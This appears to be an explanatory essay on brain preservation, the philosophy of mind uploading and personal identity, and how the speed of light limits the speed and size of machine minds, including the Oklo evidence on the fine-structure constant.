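Ordinary freezing forms ice, which tears and crushes cells. Vitrification avoids this by replacing much of the water with antifreeze chemicals, so the tissue hardens like glass. In 2015 Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco reported that worms trained to recognise a smell still remembered it after vitrification and revival. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota transplanted rat kidneys that had been vitrified for up to 100 days, and the kidneys worked. Alexander German and colleagues reported in 2025 that slices of adult mouse hippocampus recovered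 electrical activity after vitrification and could still strengthen their synapses, a process involved in learning.

Those results make it more plausible that brain tissue can survive the process, but nobody has revived a vitrified mammal or shown that its memories survived. The antifreeze can also draw so much water out of a whole brain that the brain shrinks severely and its wiring becomes hard to trace.

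Chemical fixation preserves structure more reliably. Aldehydes link proteins together and stop decay, but they kill the cells, and no known method can undo this. A fixed brain is therefore useful mainly for scanning. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation fixes the brain first and then vitrifies it for long-term storage. Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy developed the method, which won prizes from Hayworth's Brain Preservation Foundation for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018. Electron microscope images showed well-preserved synapses throughout the samples.

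The method stops all electrical activity. Long-term memory may survive this, because surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains have no detectable electrical activity, and the patients keep their memories. But those patients' cells are still alive, with their molecules largely intact, so the operations don't show how much of that structure a scan would need to capture. The laboratory results also depend on starting preservation quickly. When a person dies unexpectedly, the brain may go without blood flow for hours before anyone can preserve it, and its structure deteriorates during that time.

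### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists whether memories could survive in the structure of a preserved brain. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memory depends mainly on connections and synaptic strengths, rather than on finer molecular details. The respondents disagreed on how much detail a scan would have to capture. They were then asked to assume that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation had worked perfectly.

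| What might be possible in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
| Emulating the brain, with activity recordings only from other animals of the species | 40% |
| Emulating the brain, with recordings from the same animal before death | 62% |

Answers to the question about decoding memories clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, with relatively few in between, which the median doesn't show. The first two figures are surprisingly close, given that emulating a whole brain requires far more information than decoding a few memories and so should be noticeably less likely. Some respondents may think that a preserved brain keeps either nearly everything or nothing useful, but others were probably guessing.

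Of the people the survey reached, only 7 percent of the conference attendees and 12 percent of the memory specialists took part. Kendziorra also works for a foundation that preserves people, but the invitations mentioned only memory research. The specialists' median estimate for decoding memories was 30 percent, compared with 50 percent for the others, but the difference could be due to chance.

The typical respondent expected a worm brain to be emulated by about 2045, a mouse brain by 2065 and a human brain by 2125, with a one-in-ten chance of a human emulation by 2075. Kurzweil predicts the Singularity for 2045, about when these respondents expected the worm emulation. Some people who work on emulation are more optimistic. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away", and Asimov Press expects that some of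 its readers will live to see one.

The survey took place in late 2024, and AI has improved so much since then that respondents might now give earlier dates. AI could bring a human wiring map closer by making tracing cheaper, and it could also help infer how cells behave from their shape and molecules. But it would need many more recordings from living brains to learn how to make those inferences.

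## Whether a copy or replacement would be the same person

Suppose that a woman dies, technicians scan her preserved brain, and they start running a perfect emulation of it. The emulation remembers her childhood, recognises her children and is sure that it is her. She may still not have avoided death, because the emulation might be a new person with her memories.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, separates the question of whether an emulation is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it, from the question of whether it is the same person as the original. The original person survives only if the answer to both is yes.

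### Would it be conscious?

Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what they are made of. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious, so in their view an emulation would feel nothing even if it complained of pain. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He grants that nobody knows how a computer could be conscious, but says the same is true of a brain.

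In his main argument, Chalmers imagines replacing a brain piece by piece with circuits that respond exactly as the old pieces did. The person would behave the same throughout and describe their experiences in the same way. Their consciousness must then vanish suddenly, fade or remain. If it vanished when one component was replaced, engineers could replace that component in ten smaller pieces instead. Repeating this would eventually show either that consciousness fades or that replacing a single neuron switches it off, and the single-neuron case is very hard to believe. If consciousness faded, someone might see only greys while sincerely praising the colours of a sunset. Chalmers finds that implausible too, and concludes that consciousness would remain.

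A biological theorist can reply that people are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience. In Anton syndrome, people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. But they bump into things, and the damage explains their mistake, whereas someone with the replacement circuits would have no such fault. Chalmers's argument therefore makes it plausible that consciousness would remain, but doesn't prove it. The argument also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does.

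In some theories, whether something is conscious depends on its hardware, but the hardware doesn't have to be alive. According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. The theory implies that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect brain emulation, but that chips wired like a brain might have a lot. If the theory is right, replacing someone's neurons with artificial ones could keep them conscious, but emulating their brain on an ordinary computer could not.

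### What makes someone the same person

A conscious emulation might still be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of experience. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead, so being exactly like a person isn't enough to be that person.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers who have written on the question since the early twentieth century favour some psychological account. The simplest version says that you are the same person as anyone whose experiences you can remember. This fails for an old woman who remembers her career as a lawyer but has forgotten her student days, which she still remembered when she was a lawyer. She would be the same person as the lawyer, and the lawyer the same person as the student, but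 she would not be the same person as the student. Later versions say that you remain the same person through a chain in which each day's beliefs, memories and intentions largely produce the next day's. Eric Olson explains that supporters of uploading apply this to the emulation, because its mental states resemble the original's and are caused by them.

On biological accounts, a person is a living organism or a living brain and lasts as long as that organism or brain does. This fits the ordinary belief that each of us was once a fetus, which had no memories to pass on. It fits less well with brain transplants. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, the person who woke up would remember your life, and most people feel that you would go with the brain, even though the organism you started as would still be on the operating table.

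Kurzweil's position is close to the psychological account. He calls himself a patternist because he thinks a person is a pattern that persists while the matter in it changes.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Gradual replacement seems safer than copying because the old person never obviously stops. The argument that the person survives goes like this:

1. Replacing one neuron with an artificial part that does the same job leaves the same person.
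2. This holds at every step, however many neurons are already artificial.
3. If every step leaves the same person, so does the whole series.
4. So someone whose entire brain becomes artificial in this way is still the same person.

In Chalmers's version, engineers replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. If his brain has 86 billion neurons, they replace about 330 neurons a second.

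Healthy adults lose tens of thousands of neurons a day and carry on. This counts against the objection that replacing even one neuron could do harm, which would mean that a single cell could make the difference between life and death.

The claim that every step is alike is easier to attack. Replacing one neuron in a living brain may matter as little as replacing a hip, but that doesn't show that it matters as little when hardly any living brain is left. If people are living brains, Dave dies at some point during the replacement. If they are whole organisms, he might live on with an artificial brain, as patients do with artificial hearts, but he would die when his body did. The usual reply is to ask which neuron's replacement killed him. A biological theorist can answer that no single replacement had to, since ordinary dying has no exact moment either.

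Inferring that Dave survives the whole series because he survives each step resembles a famous bad argument. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so taking grains one at a time should still leave a heap when no sand is left. But with strict identity the inference is valid, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c. A critic must therefore say that somewhere in the series there is no definite answer to whether this is still Dave, or that survival comes in degrees. If each of the 100 steps preserved 99 percent of what matters, 0.99^100 of it, or about 37 percent, would remain at the end.

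Chalmers replies that, by the same reasoning, ordinary life would gradually kill everyone, because the brain constantly replaces its matter. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks new matter is the problem, but a weaker one to a biological theorist, because a living cell replaces its molecules with others of the same kind and stays alive.

He then speeds the process up. If Dave survives replacement over years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive it over hours or seconds, and the fastest version replaces the whole brain at once. A pessimist can answer that Dave survives because of the stages in between. A ship whose owners replace its planks over many years is still the same ship, but a replica built from scratch is a new one. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends only gradual uploading, by appealing to immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states bring about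 its own later ones. The working brain does this during gradual replacement, whereas copying relies on a scanner and a file to transfer the brain's state.

Chalmers also argues that if Dave stays awake throughout, he has one unbroken stream of consciousness, which is a very strong reason to think he survives. An article from Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, objects that such appeals to continuity conflict with how doctors and society treat real patients. For example, when cooling silences a patient's brain during surgery, nobody thinks a stranger wakes up afterwards. But this shows only that people can survive a break in the stream, and an unbroken stream could still guarantee survival.

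### When there are two

Copying runs into trouble when the scan leaves the original alive. Chalmers calls the two resulting people BioDave and DigiDave. Suppose Dave is identical with both:

BioDave = Dave and Dave = DigiDave, so BioDave = DigiDave.

But BioDave could die in a car crash while DigiDave carries on, and nobody can be both dead and alive. So Dave can't be identical with both. Destroying the original doesn't remove the problem, because anyone with the file could start two emulations, and the same proof would apply to them.

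In his 2005 book, Kurzweil recognized that a copy of him might not be the same person. He imagined someone copying him in his sleep and telling him in the morning that his old body was no longer needed, and he said he might object.

The pessimist argues that if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it would be odd for destroying BioDave to make him Dave. One answer is that a person survives as their closest continuer, the best available successor. On this view, DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone, so who he is depends on what happens to another body. A stricter answer is that psychological continuity preserves a person only when it doesn't branch. If a technician secretly started a second emulation, the first would then no longer count as Dave, even though the technician hadn't touched it.

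Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, defends another solution, that there were two people even before the copying, who shared their early lives as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. This is consistent with the logic of identity, but it makes the number of people in a room today depend on whether a technician copies one of them next year.

| Account | Original destroyed, one copy | Original left alive | Gradual replacement |
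|---|---|---|---|
| Closest continuer | The copy is Dave | The original is Dave | Dave survives |
| Psychological, no branching | The copy is Dave | Neither is Dave | Dave survives |
| Lewis | The copy is Dave | There were two people from the start | Dave survives |
| Biological | Dave is dead | The original is Dave | Dave dies with his living brain or body |

The entries for the three psychological accounts assume that emulations are conscious and that a scan counts as the right kind of causal link.

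Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading could work only if a mind were an abstract object that could have many instances, as a book can have many copies. Leading theories of identity treat a mind as one particular thing. Chalmers does too, so Goldwater thinks Chalmers's defence of uploading fails. An abstract object such as a novel survives the burning of one copy, but it never thinks or feels anything, which is a problem for the view that people are abstract.

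### Parfit's answer

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, thought people were wrong to worry about whether a future person would be identical to them. He imagined surgeons dividing a man's brain and putting each half into a new body. People have survived with half a brain, so the man would survive if only one transplant succeeded. If both succeed, he can't be identical with both resulting people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. But Parfit thought it would be absurd for the man to dread the operation as death, asking, "How could a double success be a failure?" He compared the operation to a drug that doubles a person's remaining years, except that the extra years run at the same time as the original ones.

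Parfit concluded that the man's relation to each successor contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though it isn't identity. What matters is mostly psychological continuity, which can hold with two people at once and can be stronger or weaker.

This helps with copies, but it also shows a weakness in backups. Suppose a woman records her brain on Monday and dies on Friday. The restored person continues from Monday, without anything she thought or felt afterward. Her friends might reasonably treat this as a small loss, since losing four days to amnesia isn't death. But the woman dying on Friday would have no successor who remembers that day. An older backup would lose more of her.

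*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* uses Parfit's view to challenge people who hope to upload themselves. They can claim to survive only if identity is just a matter of certain patterns, but if it is, the paper argues, personal survival doesn't matter in the way they assume. This is a serious problem for someone who wants above all to go on existing, but less so for someone who wants to finish a book or see their children again, since a successor with the same plans and affections might be enough.

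### Schneider's doubts about merging

Susan Schneider is pessimistic about both gradual uploading and instant copying because she thinks they raise the same problems. In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, she argues that a mind isn't a program, because a program is abstract and can run in many places at once, while a person is a particular thing with one continuous path through space and time. This is a strong objection to sending a mind to a distant computer, but a weaker one to replacing neurons where they are.

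Schneider also describes a slower route in a thought experiment from her earlier work, which she and Mandik adapt in *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*. Someone starts with an internet connection in the retina and extra working memory. Small upgrades accumulate until the person's abilities are no longer clearly human by 2060, and by 2250 their mind runs on silicon.

Chalmers thinks people could survive even a complete redesign of their minds if each stage were reasonably continuous with the last. A four-year-old becomes a very different adult without dying, which supports his view. But the argument for gradual replacement depends on each new part doing the same job as the old one, and Kurzweil wants the new parts to do a much better job. Someone can therefore accept that argument and still share Schneider's doubts about the merger.

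### How philosophers voted

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey from late 2020, completed by 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited. About 1,016 respondents answered a question on whether mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain, is survival or death. The table compares their answers with those of nearly 1,600 respondents on a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter.

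| Accept or lean towards | Mind uploading | Teletransporter |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 27.5% (279 people) | 35.2% (555 people) |
| Death | 54.2% (551 people) | 40.1% (631 people) |
| Other | 18.4% (187 people) | 24.8% (390 people) |

A random sixth of the respondents were required to answer the uploading question, and the rest could choose to. Including the volunteers made little difference to the result, since "death" also led by about two to one among those required to answer.

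Both procedures replace the original with a copy, but only the teletransporter's copy has a living brain. Doubts that computers can be conscious may therefore explain much of the gap. In the same survey, 39.2 percent accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious and 26.8 percent rejected it. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, separates doubts about computer consciousness from the problem of identity, which he considers no harder for uploading than for moving a person into another body.

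The question doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual, and someone who answered "death" might expect it to produce either an unconscious machine or a conscious stranger. Bourget and Chalmers don't present the results as a guide to the truth.

### What an experiment could settle

Researchers could find out whether an artificial neuron responds like a real one, and whether an emulation knows things that only the original person knew. They could also learn more about which brain processes accompany consciousness, and the findings might count against some biological theories.

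Testing consciousness directly is harder. Schneider has proposed replacing part of a patient's brain with a chip and asking the patient whether any experience is missing. If the patient reported a gap, doctors would know this chip had failed. But a chip that copied the old tissue perfectly would produce the same reports whether or not the experience remained, so a report that nothing was missing would prove little. Chalmers expects people to stop doubting once they have friends with partly artificial brains. He is probably right that they would, but their confidence would rest on the same reports.

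Identity is an even harder question, because two observers could agree on every physical and psychological fact about BioDave and DigiDave and still disagree about which of them is Dave. BioDave and DigiDave might not know either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that perfectly duplicates a person. The original and the duplicate wake in identical boxes with the same memories, and neither can tell who is the original.

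Parfit thought such questions may have no true answer, like whether England was still the same nation after 1066. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, also question the common assumption that continued identity is objective. If identity is partly social, a court could decide whether DigiDave, Dave's digital copy, owns Dave's house. But the ruling would do little to reassure Dave if he wanted to know whether he would wake up.

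Experiments can also test the intuitions behind these arguments. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* traces the worry that these intuitions are biased to Bernard Williams, who in 1970 described a transfer of minds in two ways. In the first, two people swap bodies, and each seems to go where their memories go. In the second, someone learns that he will lose his memories and then be tortured, and he seems to stay with his body and have good reason to be afraid. If a change of wording reverses people's judgements, those judgements are weak evidence for either account.

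Someone offered an upload would therefore have to gamble. Suppose a man with 40 good years left thinks there is a one-in-four chance that an emulation made by destructive uploading would be him. The emulation would have to last more than 160 years for him to gain years on average. IEET's *Can we upload our minds?* argues against betting on survival, but says that someone about to die anyway has nothing to lose. That is nearly true, but a dying patient might have to give up their last days to be preserved in time for a good scan.

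## The speed of light and how fast a machine mind could be

An electronic mind would have a clear advantage over a brain because its signals could travel at close to the speed of light. But relativity allows no signal to travel faster than light, so the faster such a mind thinks, the smaller it must be for its parts to work closely together.

### Why the limit covers messages as well as vehicles

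Einstein built special relativity on two principles in 1905. The laws of physics are the same for all observers who move steadily in a straight line, and all of them measure the same speed for light in a vacuum, c. It follows that a body of mass m moving at speed v has the energy

E = mc² / √(1 − v²/c²).

As v approaches c, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero and the energy grows without limit. Accelerating one kilogram to 99 percent of the speed of light takes about 150 terawatt-hours, and getting it to 99.9 percent takes about 530. The extra energy is more than the electricity the United Kingdom uses in a year, but it increases the speed by less than 1 percent. The Large Hadron Collider gives protons about 7,000 times the energy they have at rest, and they still travel about 3 metres per second slower than light.

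The formula explains why no rocket can reach the speed of light. It doesn't rule out tachyons, hypothetical particles that would always travel faster than light and would need infinite energy to slow down to that speed. Nobody has found one, but if they exist, they might carry a message faster than light without anyone having to accelerate anything past the speed of light.

The speed of light limits how fast influences can travel, meaning anything one event can do to make a difference to another. Something that carries no influence along its path can move faster. If someone on Earth swept a laser beam across the face of the Moon in a hundredth of a second, the spot would cross the surface faster than light. But each bit of light in the spot comes straight from Earth, so an astronaut on one side of the Moon couldn't use the spot to send a message to an astronaut on the other.

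### A reply that arrives before the question

If messages could travel faster than light, a reply could arrive before the original message was sent, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Suppose Alice and Bob pass each other at a relative speed of 80 percent of the speed of light and set their clocks to 00:00 as they pass. Each has a transmitter whose signals travel at four times the speed of light, as measured by the sender. Each finds that the other's clock runs at √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of the normal rate, an effect physicists have confirmed many times.

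1. Alice sends a question at 16:00. By her reckoning it catches up with Bob at 20:00, when he is 16 light-hours away.
2. Bob's clock then reads 0.6 × 20 hours, or 12:00. He replies at once.
3. By Bob's reckoning, the reply catches up with Alice at 15:00, when she is 12 light-hours away.
4. Alice's clock then reads 0.6 × 15 hours, or 09:00.

Alice gets the answer seven hours before she asks the question. She may have decided to ask only if no answer has come by 10:00. In that case she asks if and only if she doesn't ask, which is a contradiction. If the signals travelled at the speed of light, the answer would reach her six days after she and Bob passed each other, and there would be no paradox.

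Signals slower than four times c can also produce the paradox. If the observers separate at a fraction β of the speed of light, the reply arrives before the original message was sent whenever the signals travel at more than (1 + √(1 − β²))/β times c, which is twice the speed of light for Alice and Bob. The more slowly the observers separate, the faster the signals must be. Reaching Andromeda within Kurzweil's 300 years would take more than 8,000 times the speed of light, and signals that fast would produce the paradox between observers separating at only about 72 kilometres per second. Some nearby stars move faster than that relative to the Sun.

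### Whether the paradox is unavoidable

The example assumes that Bob can reply and that his transmitter works just as Alice's does. *A note on a new paradox in superluminal signalling* (2017) argues that the first assumption is essential, since one-way messages can't produce a contradiction. That is right, but it would be very odd for a civilisation to be able to send such messages in only one direction.

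The second assumption is easier to question. Suppose faster-than-light signals always travelled at four times c relative to one special frame, whoever sent them. Every signal would then move forward in time in that frame, so no reply could arrive before its question. But Einstein's first principle would no longer hold, at least for these signals, because observers could use them to find out who was moving relative to the special frame.

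Several physicists think relativity leaves more room for faster-than-light signals than textbooks suggest. Geroch (2010), in *Faster Than Light?*, argues that the theory would be just as viable if it permitted them, with no change to its basic structure. Liberati, Sonego and Visser (2001), in *Faster-than-c signals, special relativity, and causality*, agree that the theory's account of motion doesn't exclude such signals, and say that whether causality would break down depends on how the signals travel. Their example is the Scharnhorst effect, a prediction that light should travel very slightly faster than c between two closely spaced metal plates. The plates supply a special reference frame, and the effect doesn't automatically allow messages into the past. It is far too small to measure.

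The paradox doesn't rule out faster-than-light signals, but anyone who proposes them must either allow messages into the past or explain what makes one reference frame special. Geroch concedes that nature seems to work against anyone trying to build a faster-than-light transmitter.

### How well relativity has held up

If nature had a special frame, it might have other detectable effects, and physicists have searched for them carefully. *International atomic clock comparison achieving 5×10^-18 uncertainty* (2026) describes one of the latest searches. Physicists in Britain and Germany each built a clock around a single ytterbium ion and compared the two through 2,220 kilometres of optical fibre, collecting 12.6 days of data in spring 2025. The clocks agreed to within an uncertainty equivalent to a drift of about two seconds over the age of the universe.

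The Earth's rotation carries the two laboratories in slightly different directions that change through the day. If light travelled at different speeds in different directions relative to a special frame, one clock would appear to gain and lose time against the other each day. The physicists looked for motion relative to the radiation left over from the Big Bang, the most natural candidate for such a frame. Under relativity, the effect should be exactly zero. They measured −2.4 billionths, give or take 2.3 billionths, which is consistent with zero and almost five times more precise than the previous best result. This test could not detect a special frame that affected only faster-than-light signals, but there would also be no evidence that such a frame exists.

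Other tests look directly for particles that break the limit. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy seemed to find neutrinos, very light particles that rarely interact with matter, arriving from Switzerland 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The main cause turned out to be a badly connected cable. Before the fault was found, Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow pointed out that a fast enough neutrino would lose its energy by creating pairs of electrons and positrons, so very energetic neutrinos travelling that fast should never arrive from far away.

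In February 2023, a neutrino reached the KM3NeT detector in the Mediterranean with roughly 16,000 times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider. *KM3NeT Constraint on Lorentz-Violating Superluminal Neutrino Velocity* (Adriani, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) calculates how fast it could have travelled without losing that energy on the way. If it came from outside the Galaxy, as seems likely, it could have exceeded the speed of light by at most about 2 parts in 10^22. If it came from within the Galaxy, the limit is about four times looser.

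Carmona, Cortés and Reyes (2025), in *Superluminal constraints from ultra-high-energy neutrino events*, found mistakes in that analysis. The true rate of energy loss is nearly three times the one KM3NeT used, and correcting this alone would tighten the limit by about 30 percent. But the standard formula also overstates the loss just above the minimum energy for the process. The neutrino's energy is uncertain too, so the limit could be off by a factor of several. A review of the event, *KM3-230213A* (2026), still treats the limit as the strictest of its kind from neutrinos.

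Some theories of quantum gravity predict that light's speed depends slightly on its energy. *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A* (2024) tested this using the brightest gamma-ray burst ever recorded. In the simplest version of the idea, the result limits any difference in speed to about one part in 10^16 at the energies observed.

If neutrinos exceeded the speed of light by 2 parts in 10^22, they would beat a beam of light by about 20 billionths of a second over a journey of three million light years. Such a deviation would revolutionise physics but would be useless for travel or communication, which counts against Kurzweil's remark that a future civilisation would harness even subtle deviations from the limit. A useful exception would have to be enormous and confined to conditions that nobody has tested, which is why proposals tend to involve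 warped space or altered constants of nature.

### Why entanglement carries no message

Quantum entanglement looks like a more promising loophole, because experiments find correlations between distant particles that no signal at light speed could have produced. Suppose Alice and Bob are in laboratories light years apart and share many pairs of entangled electrons. Each measures the spin of their electron in each pair along a direction they choose and gets either "up" or "down". If they choose the same direction, they always get opposite results. If their directions differ by an angle θ, they get the same result with probability sin²(θ/2), so at 60 degrees they agree a quarter of the time.

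Alice might hope to send a message by changing her direction. But half of her results are up and half are down, at random, and she can't choose which. When she gets up, Bob gets up with probability sin²(θ/2), and when she gets down, he gets up with probability cos²(θ/2). His overall chance of getting up is therefore

½ sin²(θ/2) + ½ cos²(θ/2) = ½,

whatever angle she picks. Bob sees the same sequence of coin tosses whether Alice changes her direction, leaves it alone or goes home. The pattern shows up only when they compare their lists of results, and one of the lists has to travel by ordinary means.

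The physicist Nick Herbert proposed a way round this in the early 1980s. If Bob could make many copies of his electron before measuring it, he could work out which direction Alice had chosen. The scheme failed because, as other physicists proved in response, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied under quantum mechanics.

The general result, that quantum correlations can't carry messages, is a theorem. *An introduction to many worlds in quantum computation* (2008) notes that it needs only one assumption, the standard rule for calculating probabilities from a quantum state. Intelligence can't get round it unless quantum mechanics is wrong. The ban on messages also seems to be more than an accident of the theory. *Local quantum measurement and no-signaling imply quantum correlations* (Barnum, 2009) showed that if quantum mechanics holds within each laboratory, the finite speed of information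 rules out any correlations between laboratories stronger than quantum mechanics predicts.

Kurzweil accepts all this. In 2002 he said that what seems to outrun light in these experiments is "profound quantum randomness", and that spreading intelligence requires information. People who cite entanglement to support his faster-than-light forecasts are therefore using an argument he has rejected.

### The speed that machines really gain

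Signals in a machine can travel much faster than signals in a brain without exceeding the speed of light. Kurzweil's ratio of three million to one compares light with the fastest nerve fibres, which carry signals at about 100 metres per second. The thinnest fibres carry them at about one metre per second. Signals in copper cable or glass fibre typically travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

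Faster signals alone wouldn't make a brain think much faster, because a neuron also spends several milliseconds adding up its inputs. If a signal took 1.5 milliseconds to travel and the neuron took 5 to add up its inputs, making the signal instantaneous would make that step of thought only 1.3 times as fast. Electronics would speed up the adding too, since a transistor can switch in less than a billionth of a second. Kurzweil estimated that a machine built like a human brain, even with the circuits of 2004, would think at least a million times faster than a person, which is fast enough for a second to feel like about eleven and a half days.

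He concluded that an hour of work by such scientists, if they were also a million times more intelligent, would bring a century of progress. A million hours is 114 years, so the arithmetic is right, but the figure covers only thinking time, not time spent waiting for experiments.

Heat would be another obstacle. A machine that did a brain's work a million times faster, using the same energy per operation, would need 20 megawatts instead of 20 watts. It would also have to be compact, because signals between its parts could not travel faster than light.

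### Speed against size

A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres per second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. Light travels about 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine thinking at human speed could be 450 kilometres across and still send signals from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does. This makes Kurzweil's plan for extra neocortex in the cloud more feasible. Signals in glass fibre are slower, which cuts the distance to about 300 kilometres, but a data centre in the next city would still be near enough.

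Speeding up the mind shrinks the distance in proportion:

largest size = 450 km / speed-up.

Because no signal can travel faster than light, a mind a thousand times faster than a person's must fit within 450 metres, and one a million times faster within 45 centimetres. At three million times, the limit is the size of a brain. If the mind running a million times faster used as much energy per operation as neurons do, it would draw 20 megawatts. In a ball 45 centimetres across, that would produce heat about four times as densely as the core of a typical nuclear reactor does, so the operations would have to use far less energy than a neuron's.

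The 45-centimetre figure is rough, because many of the fibres joining distant parts of the brain are much slower than 100 metres per second, and signals between its two halves often take 10 milliseconds or more. If a mind can work well with delays ten times as long, it can be ten times as large, or 4.5 metres across at a million times human speed. Designers could also keep closely cooperating parts near each other and send only conclusions over long distances. That would raise the size limit further, but any part that needed a distant conclusion would still have to wait for it.

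The table applies the stricter figure to larger distances. The third column gives the maximum speed at which a mind of that size could think while staying as tightly connected as a brain. The last column shows how long a one-way message would seem to take to a mind running a million times faster than a person's.

| Distance | Time for light to cross it | Top speed, compared with a person | Wait felt by a million-fold mind |
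|---|---|---|---|
| 45 centimetres | 1.5 billionths of a second | 1 million times faster | 1.5 milliseconds |
| 1 kilometre, a large data centre | 3.3 millionths of a second | 450 times faster | 3.3 seconds |
| Halfway round the Earth | 0.07 seconds | 44 times slower | 19 hours |
| Earth to the Sun | 8.3 minutes | 330,000 times slower | 16 years |
| Across the Galaxy | 100,000 years | 2 × 10^15 times slower | 100 billion years |

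### Minds the size of a planet or a galaxy

Whether a planet-sized system could be one mind depends on how quickly it has to respond. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to something unexpected, and light can travel to the other side of the Earth and back in less time than that. A planet-wide system could therefore respond to events as a whole about as quickly as a person does. It could not do so at a million times human speed, because the round trip would then seem to take about a day and a half. Its parts would be more like colleagues on different continents who exchange letters and do most of their thinking between replies.

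Kurzweil expects that a million machines will be able to merge into one and then separate again. That seems possible for machines in the same building. Two machines as far apart as the Earth and the Sun could also merge, but to think as one they would have to slow down so much that a thought that takes a person one second would take them almost four days. If they kept to full speed, each would wait what felt like 32 years for a reply, and would learn and change so much in that time that it would be hard to call the pair a single mind.

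A mind the size of the Galaxy, connected as tightly as a brain, would need nearly 70 million years for a one-second thought. If it had started at the Big Bang, it would have done less than four minutes' worth of thinking by now. In his 2002 talk, Kurzweil wondered whether the intelligence that fills the universe would be many beings, one being or a merger of everyone. Unless signals can travel faster than light, these delays mean it would be many beings, even if they all descend from the same program.

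Identical copies that started with the same plan might still act together to some extent without communicating, even on opposite sides of the Galaxy, because each would know what the others had agreed to do. But the plan could cover only what they knew when they parted. If one copy discovered that the plan was a mistake, those on the far side would keep following it for the 100,000 years its warning took to reach them.

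## Proposed ways around the speed of light

When the website Edge asked scientists and writers in 2005 what they believed but could not prove, Kurzweil answered that "we will find ways to circumvent the speed of light" as a limit on sending information. He suggested that engineers might raise the speed of light, citing evidence from an ancient natural reactor that it may already have changed. If that proved impossible, he said, a civilisation might use wormholes as short cuts. Physicists have also studied another proposal, the warp drive.

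### The reactor at Oklo

The hope of changing the speed of light depends on the fine-structure constant, the pure number of about 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists call it alpha and define it as

α = e² / (4πε₀ħc),

where e is the charge of the electron, ε₀ the electric constant and ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π. If alpha fell while those three quantities stayed fixed, c must have risen.

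Evidence about alpha's past comes from Oklo, a uranium mine in Gabon. In June 1972 analysts noticed that its ore contained slightly less uranium-235 than the usual 0.7202 percent. Fujii explains in *Oklo Constraint on the Time-Variability of the Fine-Structure Constant* that the missing uranium had undergone fission in natural reactors about 1.8 billion years ago. At that time uranium-235 made up about 3.7 percent of natural uranium, a share similar to that in modern power station fuel, and groundwater slowed the neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. One of the reactors apparently ran for half an hour at a time until it boiled its water away, then took up to two and a half hours to cool and start again.

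Fission produces samarium-149, which captures neutrons very readily if their energy is close to 0.0973 electronvolts. This energy is so low because much larger contributions, of millions of electronvolts, almost cancel. One of them is the electrical repulsion between protons, which depends on alpha, so a change in alpha of one part in ten million would shift the preferred energy by about 0.11 electronvolts, more than its present value. Physicists can use the samarium left in the ore to work out how readily it captured neutrons while the reactors ran, and then infer alpha at that time.

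Lamoreaux and Torgerson (2004), in *Neutron Moderation in the Oklo Natural Reactor*, concluded that alpha, the fine-structure constant, has fallen by 4.5 parts in 10^8 since the reactor ran, and put the significance at more than six standard deviations. Earlier analysts had assumed that the neutrons had the same spread of energies as a gas at the reactor's temperature. Lamoreaux and Torgerson included faster neutrons that had not yet slowed down, but they treated the reactor as infinitely large. Kurzweil cited their result but warned that it needed careful verification. He estimated that light has sped up by about 13 metres per second in two billion years.

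He told Tipler that people had criticised the result but not disproved it. The most damaging criticism came from Lamoreaux himself, in *Time-variability of alpha from realistic models of Oklo reactors* (Gould, Sharapov and Lamoreaux, 2006), which modelled reactors of realistic size with the rock and water they probably contained. A finite reactor loses neutrons through its surface, and the one in the 2004 model could not have sustained a chain reaction. That model also had too little water, so it gave the faster neutrons about three and a half times the weight that the ore indicates. The realistic models put alpha two billion years ago between 2.4 parts in 10^8 below and 1.1 parts in 10^8 above its present value, which is consistent with no change.

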